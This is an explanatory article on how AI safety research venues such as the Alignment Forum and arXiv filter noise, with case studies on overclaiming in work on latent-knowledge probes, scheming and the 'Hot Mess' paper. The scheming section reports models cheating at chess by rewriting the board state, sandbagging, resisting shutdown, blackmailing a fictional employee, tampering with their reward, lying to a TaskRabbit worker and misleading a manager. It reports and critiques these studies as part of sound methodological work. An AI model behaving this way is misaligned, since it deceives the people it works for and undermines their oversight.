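# Signal-to-noise and quality control on the Alignment Forum and similar venues for AI safety research

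## What these venues are and what noise means on them

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting highly capable systems to behave in ways people would accept, even in situations their developers did not foresee. Much of this work never goes through formal peer review, or does so only after it is public. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other specialists to assess a paper before accepting it. Researchers post their work on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, which are public discussion sites, or upload it to arXiv, a free online archive of scientific papers. A paper made public before peer review, or without it, is called a preprint.

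These venues publish quickly, and they carry a good deal of weak work alongside the strong. A venue's signal-to-noise ratio is the amount of work it shows readers that is worth their time, relative to the amount that isn't. Moderators, voters and journal editors all try to raise that ratio, and each sometimes filters out work that deserved readers.

### The venues

LessWrong is the oldest of the three discussion sites. It opened in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, founded on essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak, and in late 2017 a full-time team, now the Berkeley nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, relaunched the site on new software. LessWrong takes essays on almost any subject. Its AI posts include experimental reports, forecasts and arguments about strategy, and newcomers to alignment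 research post their first attempts there.

The same team opened the Alignment Forum as a beta in July 2018 and launched it fully that October, to replace the Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site from around 2015. The new site was for technical discussion among people already working on alignment. It shares a database with LessWrong, where every Alignment Forum post also appears, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Before the launch, the team asked 34 invited users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything on the site). New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods 4.1. Posts forecasting when advanced AI would arrive averaged 2.2.

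At the launch in 2018, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but they now thought an online forum could do peer review faster and more thoroughly. In 2021 they gave their reasons: work is published immediately, anyone can link to it, and many readers rate its quality by voting and commenting after publication, instead of a few reviewers deciding beforehand whether it appears. The team also deliberately accepted unpolished work. As a rule of thumb, a thought was worth posting if it was worth raising with a colleague in the lab.

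*Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform* makes a case for publishing unfinished work by comparing it to basic research, which private companies underfund because they cannot capture all the gains. Rough ideas, early results and new ways of framing a problem are hard to turn into academic prestige, so universities produce too few of them. Daniels-Koch credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with drawing out more of this work. If that is right, a forum that admitted only polished papers would lose much of its purpose.

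The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Reducing risks from AI is one of the movement's main causes, and much of what the forum publishes on the subject is about careers, hiring, funding and how to build up the field. In a typical post under the topic heading *AI risk*, a career coach with more than 70 clients asks AI safety organisations to stop telling applicants that they are desperate for talent while rejecting most of them.

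arXiv has no discussion threads or votes. It carries full papers, and the habit of putting alignment research there quickly, without waiting for reviewers, is widespread enough that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists it among the obstacles to surveying the field. Surveys that wait for peer review have the opposite trouble. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covered peer-reviewed literature, and its authors recommend that later reviews take in preprints, technical reports and the substantive research on online forums.

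In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) mapped how the work divides between the Alignment Forum and arXiv. They converted titles and abstracts into numerical representations of meaning, used these to group similar articles, and looked at where each group appeared. Theoretical work, including the conceptual foundations of alignment and the study of human values, tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied work on training and testing systems tended to go to arXiv. Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, while some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. Readers therefore have to check arguments more often on the Forum and experiments more often on arXiv.

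### How much they publish

By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the Alignment Forum. A year later Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 Forum posts, 28,252 LessWrong posts on all subjects, and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. They found that output on the Forum and arXiv grew from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Their arXiv count depended heavily on how they searched. When they trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it over arXiv's AI section, it picked out 4,621, several times the number on their hand-extended list. Some of those will have been false matches.

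In November 2025 LessWrong carried 748 posts, but 212 came from participants in a residency that required a post every day, so the other 536 are a better guide to an ordinary month. One commenter counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026. Both figures cover every subject, not only AI. The word "accepted" matters because a staff member reviews each new user's first post or comment before it goes live, as the site's team explain in *[New] Rejected Content Section*.

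The number of peer-reviewed safety papers has also grown. By one automated count, the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 744 in 2025, and ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026.

Nobody reads all of this closely. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* probably comes nearest. It processed every arXiv paper on alignment and every Alignment Forum post from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, according to its *Methodology* page, and organised about 800 links into research agendas. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of the areas covered. The review is useful for seeing what research exists, but two hours is not usually enough for a non-specialist to tell whether the experiments behind an agenda are sound.

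### Four kinds of noise

Some complaints about noise are about a post's subject, not its quality. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Why is almost every post on the front page about AI safety*, one user replied that AI safety was what people were writing about, and others pointed to the setting that hides such posts. A reader who cares about global health can fix that problem with a filter. A specialist who wants to read AI safety research has the harder problem of working out which of it is good. That reader faces four kinds of noise, which call for different checks.

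A wrong result is one whose central finding is false, perhaps because of a bug in the code or a gap in a proof. Finding the error usually means redoing some of the work, and few people seem to do that. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small, only one person coded it, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. The measure would also miss a replication posted after the paper came out. Still, the result suggests that checking is not routine in the field.

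An overclaim is a statement in a title, abstract, post or announcement that is stronger or more general than its evidence supports. Suppose a team finds that one language model misleads its opponent in 12% of rounds of an artificial game, and titles the paper "Language models deceive their users". Rerunning the experiment would reproduce the 12% but wouldn't reveal the problem, which is that the title claims more than the result supports. A reader who reads past the title can often catch this by comparing it with the result, without needing the code.

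Other posts are sound but add nothing because someone has already made the point. The way the field communicates makes this easy. Kirchner and colleagues describe researchers exchanging ideas through preprints, forum posts, talks, semi-public notes and instant messages, and they blame this emphasis on speed for making the research hard for newcomers to navigate. People who can't find earlier work sometimes redo it. Repetition wastes readers' time when an author presents an old idea as new, but it can also be useful. The Alignment Forum's invited users gave clearer explanations and summaries of earlier research a respectable 3.7 out of 5.

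Another kind of noise is text that looks like research but makes no claim that anyone could use or test. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, describes this in *Raemon's Shortform*. Raemon first estimated that the site was getting 10 to 20 new users a day who believed they had discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot, and whose posts generally looked machine-written. A colleague's table later suggested an average nearer 8 a day, up from less than 1 in earlier periods. Eight months on, such posts had become less common, and more polished write-ups of machine-learning experiments had replaced them. These used the right vocabulary and looked plausible at a glance, but usually failed to explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate work.

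### Why quality is hard to judge

Moderators disagree partly because the field has few agreed methods for judging research. In much of machine learning, researchers compare systems on shared public tests, so everyone can see when a new method scores no better than the old one. Alignment has fewer such tests. Some researchers call it pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has not settled on a common approach, and Kirchner and colleagues found that even articles a computer groups together by topic need not share a method. They suspect this may be a strength for now, since exploration keeps a young field from settling on one approach too early. But it leaves reviewers without a standard checklist, and they may have seen too few examples to tell whether an unfamiliar method is an advance or a mistake.

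Feedback is also slow, and for some claims it may never come. One good demonstration can strongly support a capability claim, that a system can do something, but a safety claim is that a system will not do something, even under conditions nobody has tried. Navaie points out that researchers cannot responsibly test safety claims to the point of failure when that failure would be a catastrophe, and that a deceptive system might behave well because it is being evaluated. Even where testing is possible, showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and the result holds only if the trials resemble real use. Aviation can set numerical targets for catastrophic failure because it has accident records and well-understood ways for aircraft to fail, but Navaie notes that alignment has neither. Years can therefore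 pass without any event that shows whether a safety argument on a forum is sound or flawed.

Distributed rating is only as good as the judgement of the readers doing it. A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* predicted, without much confidence, that forum reviewers would not engage well with the details of papers, because comments on existing posts seldom did so and typical commenters did not know enough machine learning. This is one person's impression, but it points to a real weakness in the founders' plan, which was to replace a few chosen experts with many readers and assumed that enough of those readers would also be experts.

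### Precision and recall

Any quality check makes two kinds of mistake. It lets in some posts that are not worth reading and keeps out some that are. The first mistake lowers precision, which is the share of admitted posts that are good, and the second lowers recall, which is the share of good posts that are admitted. A false rejection is a good post that the check turns away or leaves unseen.

A hypothetical forum receives 500 posts a month, about as many as LessWrong, and 50 of them are worth a specialist's time. A filter admits 80% of those 50 and 5% of the other 450, so on average readers see 40 good posts and 22.5 others. Precision is 40 divided by 62.5, or 64%. Recall is 80%, and the filter rejects 10 good posts a month.

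More generally, if a share *g* of submissions is good, and the filter admits a fraction *a* of the good posts and a fraction *b* of the rest, then recall is simply *a*, while precision is *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*). Moving the bar up or down changes *a* and *b* together:

| Filter | Good posts seen | Other posts seen | Precision | Recall | Good posts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 450 | 10% | 100% | 0 |
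| Looser (admits 95% of good, 20% of rest) | 47.5 | 90 | 35% | 95% | 2.5 |
| As above (80% and 5%) | 40 | 22.5 | 64% | 80% | 10 |
| Stricter (50% and 1%) | 25 | 4.5 | 85% | 50% | 25 |

The best row depends on how much time the reader has. Someone who picks 20 posts a month at random will find 2 good ones with no filter, about 13 with the original filter and about 17 with the stricter one. The stricter filter is better for that reader, and the 25 lost posts hardly matter because the reader had no time for them anyway. It is much worse for a researcher who needs to know everything relevant to a narrow problem, or for someone who wrote one of those 25 posts. A filter that judges each post more accurately can improve both figures at once, but accuracy takes expert time, which the forums are short of.

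The formula also shows how an increase in bad submissions lowers precision. LessWrong's team reports that new content on the site more than tripled during 2025, and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI-written text. Suppose submissions to the hypothetical forum triple to 1,500 and the number of good ones stays at 50. With the same standard, the filter still admits 40 good posts but now also admits 72.5 bad ones, so precision drops from 64% to 36%. To get back to 64% without losing more good posts, the filter would have to admit only about 1.6% of the bad ones instead of 5%. If the moderators can't tell good posts from bad that much more accurately, they have to raise the standard and reject more good posts.

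Real forums cannot calculate these figures directly because no one has the true list of 50. Readers see the weak posts a forum accepts but not the good ones it rejects, so their complaints tend to push it towards stricter standards. LessWrong partly corrects for this by publishing new users' rejected first posts and comments, usually with a reason, so anyone can check for mistaken rejections. The log does not show which good posts were accepted but went unread.

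## How overclaimed results arise

A title like "Language models deceive their users" usually results from several decisions. The hypothetical team behind it began with a sound result, the 12% from its artificial game. The claim then became stronger at several points before publication, and most of the changes would have seemed harmless to whoever made them.

### From experiment to headline

Nobody can test every model in every situation, so the team chose one model, one card game and one set of instructions. Because a transcript doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead, the team counted statements that contradicted the model's own cards, including honest mistakes.

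*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a case of overclaiming in a report on models that cheat at chess. In the experiment, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the stored position of the pieces in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. That behavior is hard to interpret as anything but cheating. But the report's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though it might simply have played badly.

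Researchers sometimes choose which results to report after seeing them. Suppose the card-game team tried five versions of its instructions, and the model misled its opponent in 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 12% of rounds, an average of 5.2%. The team may write up only the fifth version, sincerely believing that it was the best test because it brought out the behaviour most clearly. Readers would then see the 12% figure and have no way of knowing about the other four versions.

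Then the team needs a word for what it found. "Deceived" is shorter and less clumsy than "contradicted its own cards", but deceiving someone normally involves knowing the truth and wanting the other person to believe something else, and the team measured neither. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) calls this a suggestive definition. An author gives an everyday word a technical meaning, and the word keeps its everyday connotations without any argument for them. The paper also warns about "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack several meanings together. One of its examples is "interpretability", which can mean different things in different papers.

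The team has only a few sentences in the abstract to summarize months of work, and the experimental conditions are the easiest thing to cut. "One model, in one card game, under one set of instructions" becomes "language models". The social media announcement is even shorter, and is often written in a hurry for people who will never open the paper. Journalists and other readers may lose more of the caveats, but the team has already dropped several by then.

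A well-known story about GPT-4 shows how much missing experimental conditions can matter. OpenAI's report described the model trying to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretending to be blind to get the worker's help. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much prompting the lie needed. The New York Times later retold the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity.

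### Why authors overclaim

Critics within the field say its incentives push authors to overclaim. Where there are few agreed standards of rigour, attention tends to go to whoever publishes first, names a new phenomenon or writes impressive-looking mathematics. Advocates, journalists and policy groups then choose which results to pass on. Most of them can't judge the methods, so striking claims have an advantage over careful ones. Attention can also bring funding. Lipton and Steinhardt describe investors funding machine-learning startups, sometimes on the strength of a single paper, and in Lipton's experience, press coverage of the research helped attract them.

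Summerfield and colleagues add sincere worry about powerful AI to the career motives. Most safety researchers feel it, and worried people are inclined to read ambiguous behaviour as a sign of what they fear. The papers reporting such behaviour also come mostly from a small, overlapping group of authors, who may be too close to challenge one another. But sincere worry could also discourage overclaiming, because someone who thinks alignment is the most important problem in the world has a good reason not to let colleagues waste time on an inflated result. We can't tell from these arguments about motive how often researchers overclaim.

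A common reply is that academic machine learning has the same faults, and its history supports this. In 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt listed four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. Their examples include some of the field's most influential work. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks, explained the technique's success by "internal covariate shift", a term it never defined precisely. Other authors then repeated the explanation as fact. The paper on Adam, a widely used training algorithm, contained a theorem whose proof was wrong. A later analysis of one "reading comprehension" test found that a system could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and that only 2% required several.

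These papers appeared at peer-reviewed conferences, so publishing on forums can't fully explain overclaiming. Reviewers may even encourage it. When Lipton was a PhD student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, because equations persuade reviewers of technical depth.

The comparison doesn't entirely excuse alignment research, because machine learning has shared tests that sometimes expose inflated claims. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who traced a series of supposed advances in network design to better tuning. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Alignment has fewer such tests, so a bad explanation may last longer.

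Lipton and Steinhardt also take seriously the objection that higher standards would slow the field down. The breakthrough 2012 paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing which ones mattered, and some proved unnecessary. Those tests required so much computation at the time that waiting for them might have done the field more harm than good. Lipton and Steinhardt answer that most of what they ask for takes only a few extra days, and that authors should ignore the standards if an idea can't be shared otherwise.

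### Discovering what a model knows

Language models sometimes output falsehoods even when they seem to have the correct information. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to extract that information from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, using a method that didn't need labels showing which answers were true. If this worked reliably, it could help catch a model whose answers to users contradicted the information it had.

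Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search or CCS, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It feeds both versions to the model and records the activations. It then adjusts the activations to remove the obvious difference, that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Finally it trains a probe, a small classifier that turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Call these probabilities *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

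[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a model are likely to share it, so a probe with a low loss should be tracking which statements the model represents as true.

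"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had already trained on most of the data. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. CCS sorts answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group means "true", so the authors scored it both ways and kept the better result. This gives CCS a small advantage, since the same scoring on 400 test questions would raise the expected score of random guessing from 50% to about 52%.

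The abstract also reports that CCS stays accurate "even when models are prompted to generate incorrect answers", but the evidence that it keeps working when a model's answers get worse came from a single model. The prompts began with a series of wrongly answered questions meant to mislead the models, and most of the models weren't misled. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which is encouraging.

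A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed the central argument that consistency singles out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, *h* is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the first term of the loss is [*h* − *h*]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* must be zero. A probe that tracks any yes-or-no property therefore scores perfectly, whether or not that property has anything to do with knowledge.

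The proof shows that such probes can exist, but Farquhar's team acknowledge that it doesn't show training will find them, so they ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, then trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter model from 50 random starting points. With the original prompts, the probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones, much as Burns and colleagues had reported. With the extra word, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and in many runs CCS learned to identify the word perfectly.

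The team then replaced "Banana" with something more likely to appear in real data, the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict what Alice thought of the film. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude but never gave her answers. On the questions where her attitude mattered, almost half the CCS probes still learned her view. This is a serious problem for detecting dishonest models, because a probe that tracks a character's beliefs could give a high-confidence wrong answer about what the model knows.

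Farquhar and colleagues reproduced the high accuracy on ordinary prompts, but the explanation for it failed. Burns and colleagues had called their work an initial step and a proof of concept, and their paper contained a clue to the problem. They reported that they could often find the same direction with a standard technique that looks for the axis along which the data vary most. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation, based on Burns's results, that this simpler technique was 97–98% as effective, so the consistency argument may have contributed very little. Lipton and Steinhardt would call this a failure to identify the source of an improvement. Steinhardt also co-wrote the Burns paper, and in 2018 he and Lipton had written that they would probably again fall into the habits they criticised.

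Later work started from the corrected claim. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as removing the most prominent difference between the two texts, and leaves open whether the next most prominent difference is related to knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues predicted that future methods would also struggle to separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. They labelled this prediction a hypothesis, and Burns and colleagues could have done the same with the claim that few other features behave like truth.

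### Evidence for AI scheming

While the dispute over CCS was about one method, Summerfield and colleagues criticised a whole area of research, the study of whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. Their review, which has no experiments of its own, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

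The ape language studies seemed very promising, but some of the evidence was weak. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", but nobody had counted how often she produced meaningless combinations. Herbert Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, then recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a repetitive demand for an orange.

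Summerfield's team think scheming research has similar weaknesses. They say it relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its findings in language that implies models have beliefs and desires. As far as they could tell, none of the primary papers they discussed as evidence for scheming had yet passed peer review. They add that not every criticism applies to every paper, and they praise the field for releasing its data and code.

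Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about controls is easiest to see in research on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They concluded that governments and developers must recognise the problem. Summerfield's group replies that the result is equally consistent with models following instructions. That is fair if the question is whether models choose to sandbag. But a government that relies on a company's own safety tests would still want to know that the company could tell a model to hide a dangerous ability.

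In several experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. When the model sometimes keeps working, they report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then says another is better. If the model wavered just as often, the shutdown result would look more like confusion than self-preservation. This would be a good control, but they didn't run it, so their own explanation is also untested.

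Critics also object to titles such as "Language models often know when they are being evaluated". In that study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance at this task. That doesn't show that a model in the middle of a conversation is aware of being tested, although such awareness might well depend partly on the ability to sort transcripts.

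The critique itself is inconsistent about an experiment in which models used a hint to answer a question and often didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues write in one passage that the models mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases, and in another that they failed to mention it in about 20–30%. The difference matters because the authors then ask how often one should expect an omission by chance, and an omission rate of 70–80% would be much harder to dismiss.

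Some of the criticised work had already conceded part of the criticism. One paper describes a model that managed a fictional share portfolio, traded on an illegal tip and then misled its manager about it. The paper says that it studied a single example, draws no conclusions about how often this would happen, and offers the result only as an existence proof. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, opened a note on models recognising when they are being tested by saying that the analysis was less rigorous than its published papers. Summerfield's team welcome these caveats but observe that others still cite the work as firmer evidence.

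### Demonstration papers

An existence proof of this kind is often called a demonstration paper, or demo. The researchers build a scenario in which a worrying behaviour could appear, and show that it does. This establishes that a model can behave that way under at least one set of conditions. How often it would do so in ordinary use depends on how often such situations come up and how often the model misbehaves in them. A demo measures only the second, and only for the scenario the researchers built.

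In an experiment, a model might blackmail a fictional employee in 80% of runs. If one real conversation in a million puts the model in a comparable position, that scenario accounts for about 0.8 cases of blackmail per million conversations, but if one in a thousand does, it accounts for about 800. The experiment doesn't measure how often such conversations occur, so it can't show which figure is closer. And if the researchers adjusted the scenario until blackmail appeared, even the 80% partly reflects their skill at writing scenarios. Summerfield and colleagues make this point about a real blackmail experiment. In its supplementary material, the researchers acknowledge that the scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure.

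There are good reasons to use demos. They are often about future systems, and their purpose is to let researchers study a dangerous behaviour before it becomes common. Someone who doubts that a language model could ever mislead its manager can read a transcript of one doing so, instead of relying on an argument. Even a rare behaviour may matter when a company runs a model millions of times a day. Once researchers have a working example, they can also vary the conditions to see what makes the behaviour more or less likely.

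Critics object that the experiments have complicated set-ups and a loose standard for success. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic researchers demonstrated "reward tampering", where a model changes the system that scores it. The model edited a file whose name showed that it computed the reward. It did so very rarely, and only after researchers had trained it on a series of increasingly bad behaviours. Readers who already expected advanced AI to be catastrophic are likely to see this as an early example of what they predicted, while sceptics are likely to think the experiment was contrived to produce the result.

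Even when critics and defenders of a demo both accept the experiment, a reader or someone writing a press release can overclaim by turning "this can happen" into "models do this". Researchers would make this less likely by including a matched harmless scenario and reporting results from every version they tried. Measuring how often the situation arises in practice would still require data from real use.

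### The "hot mess" paper

Overclaiming can also make AI look safer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. From their results, they predicted a future in which AIs sometimes cause industrial accidents but are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal".

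They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. Bias is the consistent part, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the scatter from one attempt to the next. In its simplest form:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 when every error is consistent and 1 when the errors are all scatter, and it doesn't measure how many errors the model makes. Suppose an older model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, for a total error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 25%. A newer model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, for a total error of 0.05 and an error-incoherence of 80%. The newer model is rated far more "incoherent" even though it is less biased and less erratic.

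The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. Their most consistent result was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer and on software tasks where they took more actions. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the researchers describe the trend on hard questions as noisy.

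In a LessWrong post titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM complained that the paper gave "incoherence" a technical definition and then drew conclusions from its everyday meaning. He wrote that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent, which would not reassure anyone worried about its goals. He also criticized the paper for selective emphasis. The abstract says that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but by his count most experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving with size.

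RobertM criticized the blog post announcing the paper more harshly than the paper itself, and thought a language model had largely written the post. The post's original version claimed that the findings shift alignment priorities and that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence". He considered these claims unjustified because they extrapolated from small models to superintelligent ones.

In the comments under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the term "coherence" had confused people, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. Another apologised that the team had put the blog post together much more hastily than the paper, although more people would probably read it. The discussion supported that expectation, since one critic had read only the blog post and another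 hadn't even skimmed the paper.

But the second reply defended the paper on the grounds that two of its three comparisons of intelligence with incoherence showed a clear positive relationship and only one was mixed. That is true, but the comparisons aren't equally informative. The mixed one tested real language models of different sizes. One of the positive ones used small models trained on a toy mathematical problem, and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI systems by intelligence and coherence. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes this as a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, sent to his friends. The announcement describes the respondents as "experts". His friends may well have been experts, but a reader would weigh the two descriptions differently.

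The author also rejected RobertM's charge that the paper assumes away deceptive AI, arguing that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want and so would show up as bias. That holds if the system acts on its goal during the test. But a system that answers exam questions correctly because it knows someone is watching makes no errors for the method to classify. The paper acknowledges a related limit. It states a belief that its tasks gave models no seriously mistaken objective to learn, and a concern that consistent errors could come to dominate where training does reward the wrong thing.

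Even the result on long reasoning has another possible explanation. Harder questions take longer and might produce more scattered answers, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still gave more scattered answers, with similar accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that on many questions a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and would be weak evidence about the models. The experiment therefore shows a correlation but can't establish its cause.

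The criticism had some effect. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and in their revised announcement Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent", no longer mention shifting priorities, and list the limits of their method. But the forecast about industrial accidents is still in the paper's abstract. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in April 2026. The following month, Kinne (2026) quoted the forecast in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* and warned that it was about to enter policy discussions with the authority of peer review. Kinne has a commercial interest because she founded a company with its own method for detecting AI errors, but she is right that the forecast goes well beyond the measurements.

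## Stating a claim with its uncertainty and limitations

Hägele and colleagues corrected some of their wording only after critics objected to it. Several writing habits can help researchers catch overclaims while they are still drafting. Most involve telling readers how sure the author is and why.

### Showing how sure the author is

Many posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum open with an epistemic status, a line or two about the author's confidence and the basis for it. A useful one might read, "Epistemic status: two weekends of work, each experiment run once. Fairly confident in the measurements, about 30% confident in the explanation." "Epistemic status: exploratory" is much less useful because readers can't tell whether the author doubts the data, the argument or the prose. A single note also covers the whole post, though a dozen claims rarely all deserve the same confidence.

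Luke Muehlhauser (2017) applied the same idea claim by claim in *Reasoning Transparency*, a guide he wrote for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He thought readers of any analysis want to know how much it should change their minds. He recommended opening with a summary that links to the longer arguments, showing which considerations matter most, and stating how confident the writer is in each major claim and what kind of support it has. He used his own report on carbohydrates and obesity as a bad example, because readers couldn't tell that evidence from randomised trials had influenced his conclusion the most.

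An author can often tell readers in a few words whether a claim rests on a careful examination of studies they are qualified to judge, a quick skim, or a vague impression from conversations. Muehlhauser once introduced a claim about a sleep-measuring device with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", a phrase he thinks would rarely appear in a scientific paper. When he guessed that a better measure of sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, he added that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. In a report on consciousness, he told readers that he had held its four main assumptions before he began, so they shouldn't treat them as findings.

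For claims that matter, Muehlhauser sometimes gives a probability, because people interpret words like "plausible" differently. In a report on insomnia treatments, he wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. A footnote gave a 70% probability that he had missed fewer than five reviews of a type he defined. "Fairly complete" would be hard to disprove, but finding five more reviews of that type would disprove the claim he gave 70% to.

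One such miss wouldn't show that he was bad at estimating. A well-calibrated author is right about 70% of the time on claims given a 70% probability, so readers need many settled claims to judge the author's record. AI safety research provides few because feedback is slow. Similarly, when Muehlhauser estimated the probability that various animals are conscious, he wrote that he had little reason to think his judgements about consciousness were well calibrated. A precise number can look like a measurement even when it's a guess, so the author needs to explain where it came from.

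All this takes time. The charity evaluator GiveWell put 125 endnotes in its review of a single charity, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far. Forum authors are probably most likely to follow the quick part of his advice, which is to add a few words on the claims that matter most.

### Choosing a claim the evidence supports

Neel Nanda (2025) gives similar advice for research papers in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. Nanda works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and had supervised more than 20 papers. He tells authors to reduce a project to one to three specific claims and support each with rigorous evidence. Readers will remember only a few sentences, so the author should choose which ones.

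Nanda calls the result a narrative, and he recognises that an author who wants a neat story will be tempted to ignore results that spoil it. He therefore asks authors to assume they have made a mistake and look for it, and to aim to inform readers instead of persuading them.

Nanda also grades claims by how much evidence they need. One trustworthy example is enough to show that something can happen, but showing that it happens generally takes results from a wide range of settings. Between these are narrow claims, such as that a method works best in two named situations, and hedged claims, where the author calls the evidence "suggestive" or "tentative". He also lists guarantees, or claims that something is always true, but only for completeness, because he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning. When a claim is stronger than its evidence, the author can either run more experiments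 or make a weaker claim, which is less exciting but needs no new experiments.

Showing a single striking transcript is fair if the claim is only that a behaviour can occur. For any broader claim, Nanda wants authors to say how selectively they picked their examples and, ideally, to include some chosen at random.

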